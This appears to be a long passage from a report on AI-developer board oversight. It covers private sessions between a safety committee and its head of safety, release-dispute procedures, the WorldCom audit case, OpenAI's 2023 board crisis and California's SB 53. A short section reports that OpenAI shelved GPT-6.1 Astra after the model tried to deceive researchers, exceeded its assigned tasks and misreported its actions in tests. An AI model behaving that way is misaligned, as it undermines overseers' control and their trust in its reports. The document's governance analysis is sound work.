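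Waiting to be invited fails because directors who don't know about a problem have no reason to ask anyone to discuss it. Requesting a session also fails, because the request itself attracts attention. If Calder's head of safety asks to see the directors alone for the first time in a year, the chief executive will probably hear about it and wonder who is in trouble. The head of safety knows this, so she may put off asking until she is certain that something is wrong, which could be after the release.

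The NYSE made a similar point about the meetings that outside directors hold among themselves. Its commentary says that scheduling these meetings regularly prevents "any negative inference" when directors call one.

Executives can take a long private session as a sign that they are in trouble. In *Executive Sessions and CEO Anxiety*, a chief executive says he is fine if his directors talk without him for five minutes, but really nervous after 45. A committee can avoid sending such signals by giving the head of safety a fixed half-hour and using all of it, with routine questions if necessary.

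If directors cancel private sessions whenever there is nothing to discuss, executives will learn to see a session as a sign of trouble, which would undo much of the benefit. Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance's *Board Practices Report* (2018) surveyed 102 listed companies and found that 85% put an executive session on every board agenda, though the board might not hold it.

### Who leaves the room

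In the same survey, finance chiefs regularly attended audit committee meetings at 94% of companies, top lawyers at 84% and chief executives at 76%. An auditor who speaks only in the main meeting may do so in front of most of their potential critics.

In most private sessions, all of these people leave. In *Survey Results*, a 2006 survey published on TheCorporateCounsel.net, 68 of 79 respondents (86%) said every company employee, including the corporate secretary, left when their audit committee went into executive session. Two said the secretary or another employee stayed to take minutes, and nine said someone stayed for part of the time. The survey is small and 20 years old, so it shows only what was customary then. The 2018 survey covers who attends the main meeting, but not who leaves before the private session.

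In the 2006 survey, 66 of 81 respondents also said their audit committee met privately with the head of internal audit at least once a year, but only 17 said it did so with the chief compliance officer. Practice has probably changed since, partly because the Justice Department later told prosecutors to ask whether managers were present when compliance staff met directors. Still, a head of safety has more in common with a compliance officer than with an auditor, so directors may not be used to holding private meetings with someone in a similar role.

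Some chairs find it awkward to ask executives to leave. Jean-Pierre Garitte, a former chair of the IIA, told Rittenberg that European audit committees treat the chief executive and finance chief as guests, and that many chairs will not explicitly ask them to go. The auditor can still call the chair if something threatens their independence. If the agenda lists the private session's start time and participants, the chair doesn't need to ask executives to leave. For a video meeting, a separate link for the private session prevents anyone from staying on the call by accident.

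### What directors should ask

A private session can easily become a formality. The chair asks whether there is anything the committee should know, the auditor says no, and the session ends. The question is a poor one because "no" is the easiest answer and because the auditor must decide alone whether a doubt is serious enough to mention.

Directors will learn more from questions that assume something went wrong. The IIA's list of threats to independence is a good source of these questions. The threats include restricting access to records, narrowing the agreed scope of the work, pressing auditors to change their findings and cutting the budget too far. In its commentary, the NYSE tells audit committees to ask external auditors about significant disagreements with management. It is just as useful to ask a head of safety that question.

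| Question for the head of safety | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Which planned tests did your team skip or shorten? | Who decided, and what might those tests have found? |
| What did you have to wait for? | How many days of testing did the delay cost? |
| Which finding changed most between the first draft and the final report? | Who asked for the change? May we see the draft? |
| What did you and the head of research disagree about? | How did it end, and were you satisfied? |
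| Which of your own team's safeguards do you trust least? | Who outside your team has tried to break it? |
| Who on your team disagrees with your view of this model? | May we speak to that person? |
| What would you test if you had two more weeks? | What result would change your recommendation? |
| How much of your reserved computing time did you lend out? | Did you get it back when you asked? |
| What do you wish someone had told you sooner? | Why didn't you hear about it? |

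The last question is adapted from one that Sergio Rodriguez, head of internal audit at Watsco, recommended to audit committee chairs at a series of meetings described in Tapestry Networks' *The evolving role of internal audit* (2026). It is especially useful for a head of safety who depends on research teams for information, because the answer can show directors where that information arrives late.

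A committee cannot get through nine questions properly in one session. It could ask the first two every time and choose two or three others. The chair should begin by following up on the answers from the previous session. If the head of safety said in January that she was waiting for training records, the directors should ask in April whether she has them.

The head of AI safety is least likely to answer fully when directors ask about her own safeguards, as the experiment by de Zwaan and colleagues suggests. Directors should still ask, but compare her answer with what a separate auditor or outside tester tells them.

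### Technical help for directors

Suppose the head of safety tells the committee that a model failed in all 50 attempts to break into a test network. A director with a finance background may find this reassuring, but a specialist would want to know how long each attempt lasted, whether the model had the software tools a real attacker would use, and whether anyone had trained it for the task.

A listed company's audit committee has the right to hire advisers at the company's expense, but a private developer's safety committee has that right only if its charter grants it. Without that right, the directors would have to ask the chief executive for money to check what the chief executive's staff had told them.

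An adviser could read the test report a few days ahead, suggest questions and join the technical half of the session. The adviser should leave before the head of safety talks about colleagues, because each extra listener makes it harder to be frank. The adviser should have no financial stake in the developer or its competitors. This requirement will rule out many of the best-qualified people, so a committee may have to settle for an academic who knows the testing methods but has never worked on a model as large as the developer's.

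A committee needs less outside help if it has its own expert, such as Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's. But the other directors may then leave all the technical questions to that expert, and the committee would depend on one member's judgement and attendance.

### Hearing from deputies

The people who run the tests often know things the head of safety does not, such as which results looked odd and which shortcuts the team took to finish on time. They can also tell directors when the head of safety is the problem, for instance because she softened a finding to avoid conflict with the head of research.

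If directors regularly consult the deputies of the head of AI safety, this may weaken her authority. Staff who lose an argument with her could take it to the directors, and an ambitious deputy could use the sessions to campaign for her job. Directors might also end up handling the team's everyday disputes, which they have neither the time nor the knowledge to do.

A rota would limit these problems. Twice a year, the committee could meet two of the deputies without the head of safety, choosing them in turn so that nobody has to volunteer. The directors would ask about tests, access and unresolved technical disagreements. They would tell the head of safety afterwards which subjects came up, unless a deputy had accused her of misconduct. In a very small team she will be able to guess who said what, so the committee should not promise anonymity.

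### Minutes and legal privilege

Someone has to record the private session, even if the secretary has left the room. Wachtell Lipton note that audit committees typically keep minutes of private sessions in which they discussed significant matters. The minutes should show that directors sought the information they thought relevant and reviewed what they received. They should also record the substance of the discussion, the time spent on important issues and the documents the directors saw. Courts and regulators often treat minutes as the best evidence of what happened at a meeting.

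The minutes of a private session should fall between a full transcript, which would make people cautious, and a note that "a private session took place", which would be useless. At Calder, they might say that the head of safety reported shortening a test by four days, that the directors asked what it could have missed, and that she agreed to send the remaining results by 3 April. They would not include her opinion of the head of research. One of the directors can write this in ten minutes, and should do so promptly. In a 2007 decision, the Delaware judge Leo Strine criticised companies that give directors draft minutes months after a meeting, calling the practice "not confidence-inspiring". The committee should also turn off any automatic transcription, which would leave a word-for-word record on the company's systems.

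Records of a private session can still reach management. Wachtell Lipton advise audit committees to give the full board either a report or a copy of their minutes, and the chief executive usually sits on the board. A short report is therefore safer than the minutes. The committee should ask its own lawyer whether a chief executive who is also a director could demand to see the minutes.

Papers written for the session carry the same risk. The Society for Corporate Governance (2025) found that at 72% of companies, the chief governance officer or one of their direct reports regularly reviews all committee materials before directors get them. At most companies this officer works in the legal department. A head of safety should be able to send a sensitive memo for the directors straight to the committee's chair.

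In the United States, legal privilege generally protects confidential communications with lawyers from disclosure in court if they were made to obtain or give legal advice. A private session about test results is not privileged merely because it is private. Inviting the company's top lawyer would not protect the underlying facts either, and it would bring an executive into a session meant to exclude management.

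Directors may still need legal advice, for example on whether they have to report an incident to a regulator. The committee's own lawyer can join for that part of the session, with separate minutes. Directors should be careful about sharing the advice, because Wachtell Lipton warns that disclosing it to the full board can sometimes waive privilege. The IIA suggests that chief audit executives consult lawyers about legal protections for their information, and a head of safety should do the same before the first session.

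Without minutes of private sessions, directors would struggle to prove that they had asked about a danger, and the next committee chair would not know what the head of safety had already told the directors. A record is therefore worth keeping, even though some companies may be tempted to keep none so that nothing can come out in a lawsuit.

### What management hears before and afterwards

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) expects the chief audit executive to tell senior management about private discussions with the board, unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the discussion was about an executive's impropriety. The IIA also describes it as best practice to discuss matters with senior management before taking them to the board. It makes exceptions for sensitive matters about a senior manager and for managers who try to limit internal audit's access to key areas.

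Most problems are not secrets, so telling management about them first does not defeat the purpose of a private session. If Calder's testers are short of chips, the head of research should hear about it before the directors do, because he may be able to fix it that afternoon. Executives who keep learning of problems from directors will also start to treat the head of safety as an informer and tell her less.

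Advance notice can turn into a request for permission. An executive who hears on Monday what the head of AI safety plans to say on Thursday has three days to talk her out of it. She should tell executives what she will raise but not negotiate the wording. If she isn't sure whether a subject falls under one of the exceptions, she can ask the committee's chair.

After the session, the chair should briefly tell the chief executive what was discussed and pass on any requests, such as "we discussed access to training records and would like the delay fixed by Friday". The chair should not quote the head of safety. A request works better coming from the chair, because the chief executive has to answer a director rather than a subordinate.

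### Calls between meetings

Much of the contact between auditors and directors happens outside formal sessions. NeuGroup's *Talking Shop* (2025) summarises more than 20 anonymous answers from heads of internal audit in its network. Most had a private session with the audit committee every quarter, often for about ten minutes. Many also spoke to the chair alone beforehand, sometimes for 20 or 30 minutes, and a few spoke to the chair alone monthly or nearly monthly. The chair may therefore hear far more than the other directors do.

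Auditors who spoke to Tapestry Networks in autumn 2025 valued this informal contact highly. Susan Coleman, who runs internal audit at GoPro, said that once trust exists, auditors are ready to tell the chair "things that aren't on the deck". Committee chairs wanted to hear about problems early and directly. But a chair who hears about a problem by phone may deal with it alone, leaving the rest of the committee uninformed. Wachtell Lipton suggests that committees consider noting in the minutes significant conversations held outside the meeting.

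Larger surveys show that private sessions are common. Rittenberg reports that in 2015, 75% of audit heads whose organisations had an audit committee met with the committee at least once a year with no managers present. The figure was 84% in North America, 68% in sub-Saharan Africa, and 89% at organisations with more than 100,000 employees.

This evidence doesn't show that private contact makes a company safer or more honest. The 2015 survey counts meetings but doesn't record what was discussed, so auditors who discussed nothing important would also have answered "yes". NeuGroup's sample is tiny. The auditors at Tapestry's meetings were speaking in front of committee chairs, where people wouldn't readily describe a chair who ignored them. A better study would compare similar companies with and without private sessions and check which boards learned of serious problems sooner. Until then, the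 case for private sessions rests mainly on the plausible idea that people speak more freely when their boss is absent, and on the little effort it takes to try them.

### Matching sessions to releases

Quarterly sessions suit auditors because much of their work follows the company's accounts, but model releases don't follow that schedule. Suppose Calder's safety committee holds a private session every 91 days and each release decision stays open for 21 days. If the two schedules are unrelated, the chance that a session falls while a given decision is open is 21/91, or about 23%.

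With five releases a year, the head of safety would get to speak privately to the directors during about one release decision on average (5 × 21/91, or about 1.15). If the timing of each release were independent of the others, there would be about a 27% chance that no session fell within any of the five windows in a given year.

In practice, the calendars may be related. A considerate chief executive could schedule decisions after committee meetings, but one who wanted to avoid awkward questions could easily fit 21 days between two sessions.

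Calder could hold sessions more often, but to be sure of catching every decision it would need one every 21 days, or about 17 a year. Adding a session for each release would take at most nine a year, four regular and five for releases. The head of safety would also not have to request the added sessions, because each release would trigger one.

| Calder's private sessions | When | Who meets the directors |
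|---|---|---|
| Regular | After each quarterly committee meeting | Head of safety |
| Deputies | After two of the quarterly meetings | Two deputies, chosen in turn |
| Release | Around day 14 of the 21-day decision period | Head of safety and the person who led the tests |
| Incident | Within two days of a serious incident | Head of safety and whoever is handling the incident |

Calder should list in advance what counts as a serious incident. The list might include the theft of a model, the failure of an important safeguard after release, and a refusal to give the safety team access to a model. The head of safety should also be able to call a session at any other time, even though doing so will attract attention.

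Directors can hold extra sessions by phone, so these need not be a great burden. In the 2018 survey by Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, 91% of audit committees held at least one telephone meeting a year, and 44% held exactly four. Even so, Calder should exempt minor updates and promise only the sessions it will hold. Wachtell Lipton caution that a committee's failure to do something its charter requires may count as evidence that directors did not take enough care.

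Day 14 is a good date for the release session. By then the head of safety should have most of the results, and if she objects to the release, the directors still have a week to deal with her objection. On day 3 she may have no results to discuss, and on day 20 the launch may be too close for directors to do much.

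## Taking a disagreement to the board before a release

At Calder AI's release session, a week before launch, the head of safety can tell directors that she objects. She and the directors also need to know what should happen before an objection reaches the board, and what the board can do about it. Internal auditors have a procedure for this. The auditor and the board agree in advance which problems must go to directors, the auditor raises each dispute with management first, and the board decides whether to step in.

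### Agreeing on criteria and hearing management first

Under Standard 8.1 of the IIA's global standards, the board should agree with the chief audit executive on which issues to bring to it and how. The IIA's example is a significant risk that exceeds the board's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Senior managers help design the process, so they have less reason to complain later that the auditor bypassed them.

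"Risk tolerance" is too vague for an argument about a release, because the chief executive and the head of safety may disagree about whether a model exceeds it. An AI developer's criteria should be events that are easy to recognise:

- the chief executive keeps a launch date after the head of safety has recommended a delay;
- a test result crosses a threshold in the safety framework and an executive disputes the result;
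- someone drops or shortens a test that the committee requires for every release;
- an executive asks the safety team to change a finding without offering new evidence.

Auditors normally take a disagreement to senior managers first, so that the board gets accurate information that includes management's view. A head of safety has a practical reason to do the same. If she tells the directors that a model can write working computer viruses, and the head of research then shows that the safety team misread the test log, the directors will be slower to believe her next time.

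Under Standard 11.5, a chief audit executive who thinks managers have accepted more risk than the organisation is willing to bear raises the matter with the manager responsible and then with senior management. If they do not resolve it, the auditor must tell the board. The auditor may infer from slow progress on a promised repair that managers have accepted a risk, even if they haven't said so. By that reasoning, a chief executive who promises to fix a weak filter a month after launch has accepted the risk for that month.

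The auditor's duty ends with informing the board. The IIA states that the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk, and it leaves directors to decide how to take the matter up with management. The auditor therefore has no veto, and a head of safety who copies this model has to accept that directors may understand the danger and still let the launch go ahead.

The IIA sets no deadline for any of these steps. It suggests only that the auditor's methods might specify how quickly to communicate, in what order to approach people and when to consult lawyers. A developer has to add its own deadlines, because otherwise a chief executive could delay the process until launch by asking for more meetings.

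### How WorldCom's auditors reached the board

The best-documented test of an auditor's reporting line to the board took place at WorldCom, an American telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002. Its finance staff had made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. Many concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. These fees are ordinary expenses that reduce profit immediately, but from 2001 WorldCom recorded billions of dollars of them as assets, which made it look much more profitable than it was.

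Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom. By March 1999 the company's organisation charts showed her department reporting both to an executive and to the audit committee, according to the *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (Thornburgh, 2003). From February 2000 that executive was Scott Sullivan, the finance chief. Sullivan and Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, controlled the department's budget, staffing, pay and bonuses. At times Sullivan seems to have decided whether Cooper could speak at committee meetings.

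Cooper first clashed openly with Sullivan in March 2002, over how much money WorldCom's wireless business would fail to collect from its customers. Sullivan was angry that she had questioned the external auditor, Arthur Andersen, without first going to his controller, David Myers. He assured her that the company had set aside enough overall, then yelled at her on the phone a day or two later for continuing to ask. Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, supported internal audit in these conflicts, according to *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), the findings of three directors who joined the board after the fraud came to light.

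Ebbers resigned in April, and KPMG replaced Andersen as external auditor. In late May Cooper's team brought forward an audit of capital spending planned for later in the year or for 2003. On 29 May an employee told the auditors that part of a gap in the spending figures came from "prepaid capacity", which ran at about $800 million a quarter. He said he did not understand the entries, and nobody on the audit team appears to have heard the term before.

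Myers began to discourage the audit almost immediately. On 4 June he emailed Cooper to ask what there was to examine, since the company was spending almost nothing. About a week later Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter and then look only at the second quarter's figures, because senior managers had things to "clean up" first. Cooper carried on, and Gene Morse, a manager on her team, got into the accounting system and soon found the entries, which stood out because they were very large, round numbers.

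On 12 June Cooper told Bobbitt about the entries and about Sullivan's resistance. She also told Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge of the audit. Both men thought the entries looked wrong and encouraged her to continue, but they wanted more information before going to the full committee. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from one accounting manager to the next asking who could justify the entries. This led them to Myers, who admitted that he had no support for them and said he was not going to create any.

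On the morning of 20 June Sullivan met Bobbitt and asked him to wait until the next week to tell the committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. Sullivan defended his accounting. Some of the directors who were not accountants found his explanation reasonable, and some thought KPMG didn't know the industry well enough. The committee gave him until Monday, 24 June, to put his case in writing. At Monday's meeting KPMG rejected his theory and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom fired Sullivan, Myers resigned, and on 25 June the company announced that it had misreported $3.852 billion.

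### What the board line contributed

Cooper's team found the fraud by looking through the accounts, not through her reporting line to the audit committee. But that line gave her someone to go to when Sullivan, the finance chief, told her to stop, and it meant that his last request for a delay went to a director who could refuse it. WorldCom told the public about the fraud 13 days after she contacted Bobbitt.

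But the reporting line had existed on paper for three years while the fraud grew. Thornburgh found no sign that internal audit had raised any serious problem with the committee before March 2002, and the minutes, which he considered unreliable, record no private session with Cooper between 1999 and that month. He thought it highly unlikely that she could have raised anything serious without Sullivan or Ebbers reacting badly. The committee met three to five times a year, usually for about an hour.

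Sullivan's control over the department also affected what Cooper could find out. Several accounting employees knew or suspected that the entries were wrong, but none told her. Beresford and colleagues suggest that internal audit's reporting line to the finance chief may have discouraged them. Her department mostly examined operations and left the accounts to Andersen. For at least six months, its staff also spent most of their time on a monthly sales report for Ebbers, which was not audit work.

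Executives could also filter what reached the directors by other routes. Ron Beaumont, a senior operations executive, had a slide for the board meeting of 23 May 2002 that split capital spending between his group and a "corporate" category of about $2.5 billion. A director who saw it might have asked what the corporate money was for. Sullivan persuaded Beaumont to remove the split, promising to raise his concern with the new chief executive.

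Cooper was also lucky in her timing, because she went to Bobbitt after Ebbers had left and after Andersen had been replaced by a new accounting firm with no past opinions to defend. If Andersen had still been advising the committee on 20 June, the committee might well have accepted Sullivan's explanation. AI safety directors face a similar danger when a confident executive tells them that a worrying test result has an innocent technical explanation, so they need an adviser who had no part in the original work.

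Cooper's experience also shows why the rule about going to management first needs exceptions. When Sullivan learned what the auditors were looking at, he asked for time to tidy it up. If the executive who would hear the complaint may have caused the problem, the auditor should tell the committee's chair at the same time.

WorldCom later said it was doubling the size of internal audit, extending its work to financial accounting and changing its reporting line, according to Channel Futures' *WorldCom's Fraud*. Thornburgh concluded that the audit committee had "barely scratched beneath the surface" of the accounting issues it reviewed, eWeek reported, but he did not recommend suing the committee or the internal auditors.

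### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later concluded that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety.

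Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

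Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that while he was the company's chief scientist and a director, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not show the memo to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also conceded that he knew some of what he reported only secondhand.

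Toner and Sutskever were parties to the dispute, and Altman's side gives a different account. But if Toner is right about the safety processes, a private reporting line to the board from the people who ran them would have let directors check what Altman told them. The directors might have learned, for instance, that a safety review had not taken place, without first having to decide whether Altman was honest.

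The crisis also shows the risk to a board of skipping the slower steps. Sutskever had a reason for keeping the memo from Altman, much as Cooper had reason to distrust Sullivan. But Cooper's evidence consisted of accounting entries that KPMG could examine, and the committee heard Sullivan's defence before the company dismissed him. OpenAI's directors acted on a broad judgement about Altman's candour and gave employees few specifics, which made their decision very hard to defend once the staff revolted. A board would find a narrower dispute, about one test or one release, easier to settle and explain.

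### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to The Wall Street Journal (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

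*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model kept within what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

It is unclear who made the final decision and whether any director took part. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated, and the Foundation's safety committee would not have needed to use its power to halt a release if executives had already agreed to stop. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing, whenever it shelves a model, who made the decision and when the committee first heard of the problem.

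### Legal duties to report upward

A head of safety may have a legal duty to pass on a warning, as well as a right to do so. In January 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on a lawsuit in which McDonald's shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and deal with warning signs or report them upward.

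OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the ruling matters to their officers. If an officer in charge of safety learned that a model was helping people plan attacks and deliberately kept quiet, shareholders could argue that the officer had breached this duty. But they would have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing poor judgement. The rule may not apply to a head of safety who is not a corporate officer.

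The duty also lets a head of safety tell a chief executive who wants to keep a problem quiet that reporting it is part of the job. How directors respond also matters. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the harassment problem once they knew about it.

California's *SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced models to let safety staff report concerns anonymously through a separate internal process. The process is open to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the part of the law that governs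 advanced models.

Here, "catastrophic" describes only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control. A test result suggesting that a chatbot gives bad medical advice would probably not qualify.

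Under SB 53, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. Directors therefore receive some warnings even if the chief executive would rather they didn't, but a report filed ten days before a launch could easily reach them two months after the launch.

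SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against these employees for disclosing such dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate the problem. The list does not include journalists. It does not name directors either, but a charter that gives a safety committee power over the head of safety's appointment and removal would strengthen the argument that the committee's members have "authority over" that person.

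The protections are also limited to employees whose contracts fall under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. All of those employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, but only the staff responsible for safety risks are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

Directors have a more immediate reason to take an objection seriously, which is that a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own safety framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. But only the attorney general can bring the case, and the damage to the company's reputation from a state lawsuit over a safety failure would harm it far more than the fine.

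### A disagreement ten days before launch

Suppose Calder is about to release a new model. Calder's safety framework requires extra monitoring of customers if a model breaks into a test network in more than 10% of attempts. Ten days before launch, the testers report that the model broke in on three of 20 attempts, or 15%. The monitoring will not be ready for another month.

The chief executive points out that in two of those three attempts the model used a password that a technician had left in a file by mistake. If those two aren't counted as successes, the model succeeded once in 20 attempts, or 5%, which is below the threshold. The head of safety replies that real companies also leave passwords exposed, and that in both attempts the model was making progress before it found the file.

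Both have a reasonable case, but 20 attempts are too few to settle it. If the model's true success rate were exactly 10%, it would still succeed at most once in 20 attempts about 39% of the time (0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹). The chief executive's count is therefore weak evidence that the model is under the threshold. A hundred attempts on a repaired network would be much more informative, since a model with a 10% success rate would succeed at most four times only about 2% of the time. Each attempt takes a day, and Calder can run eight at once, so this would take 12 and a half days.

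| Days before launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The head of safety sends the result to the chief executive and the head of research, and her team removes the password from the test network |
| 9 | The three of them go through the records of the disputed attempts. The chief executive keeps the launch date, so she formally recommends a delay and tells the committee's chair the same day. The new attempts begin |
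| 8 | She writes a memo and the chief executive adds a reply. Both go to the three directors and their technical adviser |
| 7 | At the scheduled release session, the directors hear from her and the lead tester alone, and then from the chief executive |
| 6 and 5 | The adviser reads the test records, and the directors send written questions to both sides |
| 4 | The committee decides, records its reasons and tells both sides |
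| 3 to 1 | Staff carry out the decision, and the head of safety checks that any conditions are in place |

Management gets one day to respond, which is enough here because everyone already has the records. If the head of research finds on day 9 that the testers counted an attempt wrongly, the dispute may end, and the directors would then need only a short note. If the chief executive is unavailable, the matter should go to the committee anyway.

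By day 4 the testers will have finished about 40 new attempts. If four succeed, the success rate will be about 10%, which supports neither side, and the directors will have to decide without a clear answer.

### What goes into the memo

The IIA suggests that auditors document an accepted risk by describing it, explaining why it concerns them, giving management's reason for not acting, naming the person who accepted it and recording when they discussed it. Those items make a good outline for a head of safety's memo. Directors deciding whether to launch also need a recommendation and a list of what the two sides agree on.

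| Part of the memo | What Calder's head of safety writes |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to launch on the planned date, by the end of day 4 |
| Risk | Customers could use the model to break into company networks before Calder can monitor them properly |
| Agreed facts | Three successes in 20 attempts, two of them with a password left by mistake |
| Disputed point | Whether those two successes should count |
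| Reason for concern | Even one success in 20 does not show that the rate is below 10% |
| Chief executive's reason for going ahead | In the chief executive's own words, unedited |
| Who accepts the risk | The chief executive, by name, with the date of their discussion |
| Recommendation | Delay the launch by a week and finish 100 attempts |
| What would change her mind | Four successes or fewer in those 100 attempts |
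| Her own stake | Her team built the test network and left the password in it |

The memo should fit on two pages, with the test records attached. The last row is easy to leave out, but the directors can better judge her argument if they know that her team made the mistake. Naming the person who accepts the risk also helps, because a chief executive who readily agrees in a meeting that a risk is tolerable may think harder when asked to put their name to it.

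The head of AI safety should send her memo straight to the directors, and she should not edit the chief executive's reply. If she thinks the reply contains an error, she can say so in a separate note.

### What the directors can decide

Calder's charter leaves the release date to the chief executive and requires only that the committee be told of any objection. The full board therefore needs to add a clause allowing the committee to postpone a disputed release by up to 14 days. The full board would decide on any longer delay.

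| Option | When it makes sense | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the date alone | The directors find the chief executive's explanation convincing | If they are wrong, attackers get the model before the monitoring is ready |
| Launch with conditions, such as vetted customers only for the first month | The danger depends mainly on who uses the model | Someone has to enforce the conditions, and sales staff will press for exceptions |
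| Postpone by a week | More testing could settle the dispute quickly | Customers wait, and the result may still be close to the threshold |
| Refer it to the full board | The committee wants a longer delay or doubts the chief executive's honesty | It takes longer, and the chief executive is probably a director |

In this case, postponing the release by a week looks best. The testers could finish the 100 attempts with about three days to spare, and a week is a short delay for a product that Calder will sell for months. Launching to vetted customers would be the better choice if the tests needed three more months, or if the extra attempts left the rate close to 10%.

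The directors need only decide whether the company knows enough to launch, not whether the password attempts count. Whatever they choose, they should write down their reasons, including why they rejected the other side's argument. If they let the launch go ahead, they should still ask for the remaining test results and agree beforehand on what result would make Calder restrict or withdraw the model.

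### If the directors do nothing

The board might not respond because two directors are travelling, or it might meet and discuss the disagreement without reaching a decision. An auditor has no power to stop anything in either case, so management's decision stands. Many audit findings, such as a weak purchasing control, can wait until the next meeting with little harm, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back.

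Calder could reverse the default, so that a disputed launch waits until the committee answers. The chief executive would object that this turns every complaint from the head of safety into a veto whenever directors are slow to respond. The objection has some merit, because the head of safety could raise disputes when she knew the directors were hard to reach.

A limited pause would solve most of this problem. If the committee has not decided by day 4, the chair must call the full board. If nobody has decided by launch day, the launch waits up to five more days, once per release. After that, the chief executive may go ahead, but only after telling every director in writing that the head of safety objects and that the committee has not ruled. The pause gives three directors enough time to arrange an hour-long call without letting the head of safety block a product by herself.

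If Calder launches without an answer, the head of safety should keep her memo and a record of when each director received it. Directors who knowingly ignore a serious warning risk being sued for breaching their duty of oversight, and the record would show what they knew. She can keep testing and go back to the directors if the new results are worse. If she has reasonable cause to believe the model poses a catastrophic danger, and SB 53 covers her, she can also report it to California's attorney general without waiting for the committee to meet again.

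## How board reporting fails, and how to check that it works

Release sessions, memos and deadlines help only if the head of safety tells the directors what she really thinks. Research on internal auditors gives some reason to doubt that she will. In two experiments, experienced auditors gave an audit committee a more reassuring account than they gave management.

### Experiments on what auditors tell directors

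Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. Some reported to management and others directly to the audit committee, and the level of risk also varied. The auditors felt that reporting a high risk to the committee was more dangerous for them than reporting it to management, so those who reported to the committee gave lower ratings.

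The usual argument for reporting to the board predicts the opposite. One possible explanation is that when a high rating goes to management, colleagues can discuss it and may fix the problem or show that the auditor is wrong. Sending the same rating to the committee embarrasses executives in front of the people who judge them, and the auditor still has to work with those executives. Directors might also ask why the auditor hadn't raised the problem sooner. Either fear could affect a head of safety too.

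Norman and colleagues also looked at whether breaking the fraud assessment into parts helped. Doing so did not affect internal auditors the way it had affected external auditors, and it did not bring the expected benefits. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a longer scoring form will make its head of safety more candid.

Auditors' careers matter as well. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where promising staff spend a few years before moving into management. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case about a major investment that management favoured and the audit committee did not. The auditors rated the risks and made an overall recommendation. The researchers varied whether audit jobs led into management and whether the auditors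 reported to senior management or to the committee.

The reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings when audit jobs did not lead into management. When they did, auditors who reported to management gave ratings closer to what management would have liked than auditors who reported to the committee did. Reporting to the board therefore helped somewhat when auditors had a career reason to please executives.

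The results for recommendations were less encouraging. Auditors in the training-ground versions were more favourable to the investment, whoever they reported to. Auditors also recommended the investment more strongly to the committee than to management, which surprised the researchers. An auditor can apparently describe the risks fairly and still end with a reassuring recommendation, which may be the part a busy director remembers.

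The 79 participants were spread over four combinations, so each average probably rests on about 20 answers, and the surprising result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is in the same direction as the result of the larger experiment by Norman and colleagues. Nobody's real job was at stake in either study, and a real auditor might trust a committee chair they had known for years. But neither study supports the assumption that auditors automatically speak more freely to directors, and a stronger committee made no significant difference in the experiment by de Zwaan and colleagues.

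### What lenders believe and what auditors do

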